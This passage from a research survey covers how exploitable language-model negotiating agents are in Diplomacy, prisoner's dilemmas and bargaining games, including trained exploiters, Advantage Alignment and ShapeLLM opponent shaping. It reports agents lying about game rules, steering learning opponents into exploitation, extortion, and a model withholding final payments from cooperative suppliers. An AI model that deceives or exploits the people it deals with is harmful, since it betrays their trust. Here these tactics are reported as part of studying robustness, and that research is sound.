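| Imitation of human play | 54% | 22.5% |
| SearchBot | 42%, against a fast imitation of it | 5.7% |

When λ is infinite, the penalty produces the imitation network, which was the closest to human play and the easiest to exploit. A simpler program that looked only for the best reply on the current turn scored 69% against a less random version of the network. The sampled best responses of Anthony and colleagues were similarly effective against agents that had started from human imitation.

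SearchBot took at least a minute per turn, which was too slow for training, so the exploiter trained against a network that copied SearchBot's moves. The copy was weaker, so the 42% probably overstates how exploitable SearchBot is. SearchBot also had no penalty on distance from human play, so the result is only indirect evidence about agents that have one.

The experts' results are a poor guide to the worst case. They won 22.5% against the imitation network, less than half of what the trained exploiter won. People in the Diplodocus tournament had even less opportunity and incentive to exploit the agent, since they didn't know which player it was and earned an hourly wage whatever the result. One of three experts who reviewed the games said the lower-λ version was quite predictable about when it changed alliances, and called this "potentially exploitable". Bakhtin and colleagues didn't train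 an exploiter to test this.

No study appears to have attacked a free-text agent trained with a penalty on distance from human play. The closest work is the safety training by Liu, Jiang and colleagues, after which adaptive attacks succeeded less often. But their penalty was on distance from an earlier version of the model, not from human play, and they didn't compare attacks on models trained with and without it.

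Researchers could test the claim by training copies of one negotiating agent with different values of λ, including 0, and then training two new exploiters against each copy with the same budget. Training would penalize one exploiter for writing unlike a person and let the other write anything. If human-like play protects only against human-like opponents, raising λ from 0 would reduce the first exploiter's gains much more than the second's.

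## Exploitability and cooperation in mixed-motive games

Most negotiations aren't zero-sum. A buyer and a seller both gain from a sale, but each wants the larger share. The definition of exploitability from the first section doesn't work in such mixed-motive games, because it assumes that the game has one fixed value and that one player's loss is the other's gain.

### Why the zero-sum definition fails

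A mixed-motive game can have several equilibria with different payoffs. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) uses a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each gets 2 points. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither does, both get −5. In two of the equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In a third, each swerves with probability 6/7 and gets about 1.86 on average. The first driver's equilibrium payoff could therefore be 1, 1.86 or 3, so there is no single value v to measure losses from.

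The opponent's gain can also differ from the target's loss. In the Trust-and-Split game described earlier, the lie about scissors beating rock could earn the exploiter 5 extra points and make the target lose 50.

We can still calculate the most that a player can guarantee itself:

m = max_p min_q u(p, q)

In a two-player zero-sum game, m equals v, so replacing v with m leaves the old definition unchanged. In Chicken, m is 1, which a driver can guarantee by always swerving. A player who secures m may still do badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, always defecting secures m, yet two players who do this earn far less than two who cooperate.

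### Three measures in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma

In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Piche and colleagues use, each player gets 3 points in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The game lasts ten rounds, so a player can guarantee itself at least 10 points by always defecting, and two players who always cooperate get 30 each.

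We can compare three strategies: always cooperating, always defecting, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. For each strategy, we can measure how far its worst possible score falls below the guaranteed 10 points. We can also measure how far its score falls below 30 points against an opponent who plays a best response. The third measure is the opponent's advantage, which is how many more points that opponent earns than the strategy does.

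| Strategy | Worst score | Loss relative to the guarantee | Score against a best response | Loss relative to mutual cooperation | Opponent's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 10 | 0 (opponent gets 50) | 30 | 50 |
| Always defect | 10 | 0 | 10 (opponent gets 10) | 20 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 1 | 27 (opponent gets 32) | 3 | 5 |

Tit-for-tat scores lowest against an opponent who always defects, getting 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. But this opponent earns only 14 points. The best response is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, when tit-for-tat can no longer retaliate. In a zero-sum game, the opponent who earns the most also leaves the player with the lowest score, but here they are different opponents.

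Always defecting looks best if we measure loss against the guaranteed score, because that measure ignores the 20 points it gives up by never cooperating. If we compare with mutual cooperation instead, tit-for-tat looks best. The opponent's advantage over tit-for-tat is 5 points whether the scores are 14 to 9 or 32 to 27, so it doesn't show how well either player did.

Tit-for-tat falls 1 point short of the guarantee because it cooperates first. A version that defects first would always get at least 10, but two copies of it would defect in every round and earn 10 each instead of 30.

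Language models play this game very differently from one another. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models with the same payoffs and number of rounds. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. Across the repeated cooperation games in the study, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, much like the best response to tit-for-tat. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round, compared with 10–20% for people in similar experiments. Its continued cooperation makes it a more reliable partner, but also easier to exploit in the last round. Results for one model may not hold for its successor, since cooperation by OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano.

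### How Advantage Alignment works

Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to produce agents that resemble the always-defect strategy. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models through self-play in three games, and all of them became greedy. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

Piche and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with Advantage Alignment, a method that teaches an agent to return good treatment and punish bad treatment. Let A_t be the agent's advantage in round t, which is how much more it earned from that round onward than in the other copies of the same game. Let B_t be the other player's advantage. Ordinary training makes the agent's text in round t more or less likely in proportion to A_t. Advantage Alignment uses this instead:

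A_t + βγ B_t Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) A_k

The sum measures how well the agent has done so far, with recent rounds counting more because γ is slightly below 1. Training favors moves that help the other player when the agent has done well (a positive sum) and moves that hurt the other player when it has done badly (a negative sum). The number β sets how much weight this effect has relative to the agent's own payoff.

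Suppose that β is 1, γ is 0.9, and in round three the agent makes a generous offer that gives it an advantage of −0.5 and the other player +1. If the agent's advantage was +1 in each of the first two rounds, their discounted sum is 0.81 + 0.9 = 1.71. The total is −0.5 + 0.9 × 1.71 = 1.04, so training makes the offer more likely. If the agent's advantage was −1 in both rounds, the total is −2.04, and training makes the offer less likely. Ordinary training would use −0.5 in both cases.

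The formula comes from assuming that the other player follows the quantal response rule, choosing moves more often when they have higher payoffs. The agent can then encourage helpful moves by responding generously to them. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for larger groups, with a similar term for each other player.

Training needs both players' payoffs, but the finished agent sees only what any player would see. A large β can lead the agents to increase the extra term by making their own advantages negative, because a negative sum multiplied by the other player's negative advantage is positive. Piche and colleagues therefore used the smallest β that reliably prevented greedy play.

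They also kept a buffer of past agents and drew the opponent from it at random in half of the training games. In the other half, the opponent was the current version. Without the buffer, the agents turned greedy in a game about splitting hats, books and balls, but removing it made no difference in Trust-and-Split. The buffer wasn't enough by itself, because the agents turned greedy in all three games when β was 0.

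### Results and the price of protection

In the version of Trust-and-Split used for training, the players divide coins for ten rounds and see each other's hands and requests after every round, so an agent can tell when the other player has lied or been greedy. A player who always asks for all ten coins is guaranteed an average of 27.5 points per round, since the opponent can't ask for more than ten.

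Piche and colleagues compared the Advantage Alignment agents with greedy agents from ordinary self-play and with unconditional cooperators, which they had trained to maximize both players' total reward. The table gives average points per round:

| Agent | With agents of its own type | Against greedy agents | Loss relative to the guarantee | Greedy agents' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 49.9 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 33.1 |
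| Greedy agent | 27.5 | 27.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 1.3 | 3.8 |

Against greedy agents, Advantage Alignment earned 8.7 points more than unconditional cooperation, but it earned 8.3 points per round less when each played with its own type. If an agent's other partners are all of its own type, nearly half of its partners would therefore have to be greedy before Advantage Alignment earned more than unconditional cooperation.

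But much of that loss comes from failed training runs. The eight runs differed only in their random seeds, and two ended with both players greedy. If those two earned 27.5 points, the other six averaged about 46, a loss of less than 4 points. The protection would then be worthwhile once about 30% of partners were greedy. Partners can also change their behavior, and an agent that always cooperates gives them a reason to become greedy.

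As described earlier, an exploiter trained against frozen Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate instead. Cooperation is nearly the best response to a strategy like tit-for-tat, but defecting in the last round should still score higher, so the exploiter may have missed a small gain.

Prompting was less effective than training. An untrained model told to play tit-for-tat did so in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't cooperate reliably in the other two games.

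The training is also fragile. In the failed runs, the agents' language drifted until they often broke the required format. With the same settings, all three runs on another model, Olmo 3, collapsed into malformed text after about 400 steps. The researchers didn't tune the settings for Olmo 3, so the method might still work on it.

The agents weren't always fair to generous partners. In the game with hats, books and balls, they averaged 134 points against a program that always cooperated, while the program averaged 103. Full cooperation would have given each side about 128.

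### Steering an opponent that learns

Advantage Alignment is a form of opponent shaping, which means training an agent to influence how other players learn or adapt. Garcia Segura and colleagues used opponent shaping to make another agent easier to exploit. Their method, ShapeLLM, trains two copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, in different ways:

1. The two models play a 20-round game.
2. The opponent updates its weights to increase its own reward, treating the other model, called the shaper, as a fixed part of the game.
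3. They repeat this for five games. The shaper's prompt includes a running count of how often each outcome has occurred.
4. The shaper then updates its own weights to increase its total reward over all five games.

The shaper therefore learns which moves now will make the opponent easier to exploit later. This table gives average points per round after training:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
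|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 4 points instead of 5, so the shaper earned almost the maximum. Its opponent earned 0.90 less than it could have guaranteed by always defecting. The shaper cooperated just enough early in training to keep the opponent cooperating, then gradually stopped. The opponent probably failed to recover because it had almost stopped defecting, so it had few chances during training to learn that defecting earned more.

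Whether the opponent lost anything in Chicken depends on the measure. It scored 1.01, which is about what it could guarantee itself but 1 point less than it would have scored if both drivers had swerved.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also used ShapeLLM to help both players. In a stag hunt, where two hunters do best if both go for the stag, ordinary pairs averaged 1.30 points and pairs with a shaper averaged 3.96. The experiments used one small model that chose moves with a single token, so they don't show whether messages would make shaping easier or harder.

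Freezing an agent's weights would stop this kind of shaping, but an agent can also adapt within a game. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small networks, not language models, to play the prisoner's dilemma against many random strategies. The networks learned to work out each opponent's strategy during the game and respond to it. The researchers then froze one of these networks and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion: making cooperation worthwhile for the other player while taking most of the benefit. When two agents that had learned extortion trained against each other, both became more cooperative.

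Both players learned to influence each other in Advantage Alignment, but only one did in ShapeLLM's competitive games. This difference may explain why Advantage Alignment led to cooperation and ShapeLLM led to exploitation.

Some language models also give in to extortion. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models in 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against extortionate or generous programs. Models trained mainly to follow instructions often kept cooperating with opponents that exploited them. Models trained to reason tended to chase immediate gains, which undermined cooperation. Several of the reasoning models became more willing to return cooperation when reminded to maximize their total payoff.

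An exploitability test with frozen weights and no memory between games would miss this problem. If an agent will keep learning or remember its opponents in normal use, the test has to let it do so.

### Does protection make agents refuse fair deals?

An agent can avoid bad deals by refusing every deal, so training or instructions meant to protect agents might also make them refuse good ones. Wang and colleagues wrote prompt rules for their targets that could have this effect, but they tested the hardened targets only against opponents that had been trying to exploit them. An average of 5 points could come from accepting a poor deal every time, or from splitting the money evenly in a quarter of the games and refusing the rest.

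To check whether the rules made the hardened targets too suspicious, researchers could play them against the opponent from before the search, which typically split the money about evenly, and see whether the number of deals falls.

Recent evidence suggests that training can make agents tougher without making them refuse more deals. In Deal or No Deal, *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a model to stop giving in after the other side rejected its first proposal. Reinforcement learning cut the share of games without a deal from 4.5% to 0.5%. The method also made the model a tougher buyer of second-hand goods. If a seller listed an item for $200 and the model hoped to pay $150, the model's average opening offer would be about $76.

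In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they trained models to keep their users' secrets from the other side. They rewarded each reply with U − 0.5L, where U measures progress on the user's task and L measures how much private information the other side could recover, both from 0 to 1. A reply that makes no progress and reveals nothing earns 0, while one that completes the task but reveals half of the private information earns 0.75. Their 8-billion-parameter models leaked 31 to 44 percentage points less per reply and improved on the task by up to 11 points. However, the models were trained against a fixed language model and tested on single replies, so a persistent opponent might still extract the information.

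The reward can also cause the opposite problem, making an agent too willing to accept bad deals. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), a model first learned to be selective about deals by imitation, then became less selective during reinforcement learning. The reward was 0 both for walking away and for accepting a losing deal, so the model had no incentive to refuse losing deals. In Wang and colleagues' bargaining game, a reward equal to the agent's actual profit would avoid both problems, because refusing would earn more than accepting a losing deal and less than accepting a fair one.

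Some models protect themselves too harshly in repeated games. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) found that a single hostile agent placed in a group of language models was enough to end group cooperation. In every trial, Mixtral and DeepSeek permanently switched to defecting, while Qwen did so in 11 of 44. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that models cooperate less when they can recall more of the earlier play.

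In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, forgiving defections can preserve cooperation but also make an agent exploitable. Suppose the other player uses tit-for-tat but defects by mistake in the second round. An agent that never forgives a defection ends with 15 points, while one that defects only after two defections in a row ends with 27. But an opponent who knows the second agent's rule can defect in six of the ten rounds without punishment, earning 42 points and leaving the agent with 12.

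Agents can avoid punishing everyone if they know whom to trust. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents shared public reports about each other. As reports of one agent's defections spread, the others cooperated with it less, while cooperation in the main experiments stayed high. With most of the models tested, two attackers who praised each other and slandered the rest earned less than the regular agents.

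Agents that are hard to exploit may still treat their partners badly. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language models negotiated contracts and then decided each turn whether to honor them. When the other side defected, the models retaliated in 89.5% to 100% of games. But they also broke contracts with cooperative partners. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol defected on cooperative suppliers in 90% of games, usually by withholding the last payment once all the goods had arrived. The supplier then had nothing left to withhold, just as tit-for-tat can't respond to a defection in the final round. Requiring the customer to deposit the last payment with a third party before delivery would remove this opportunity.
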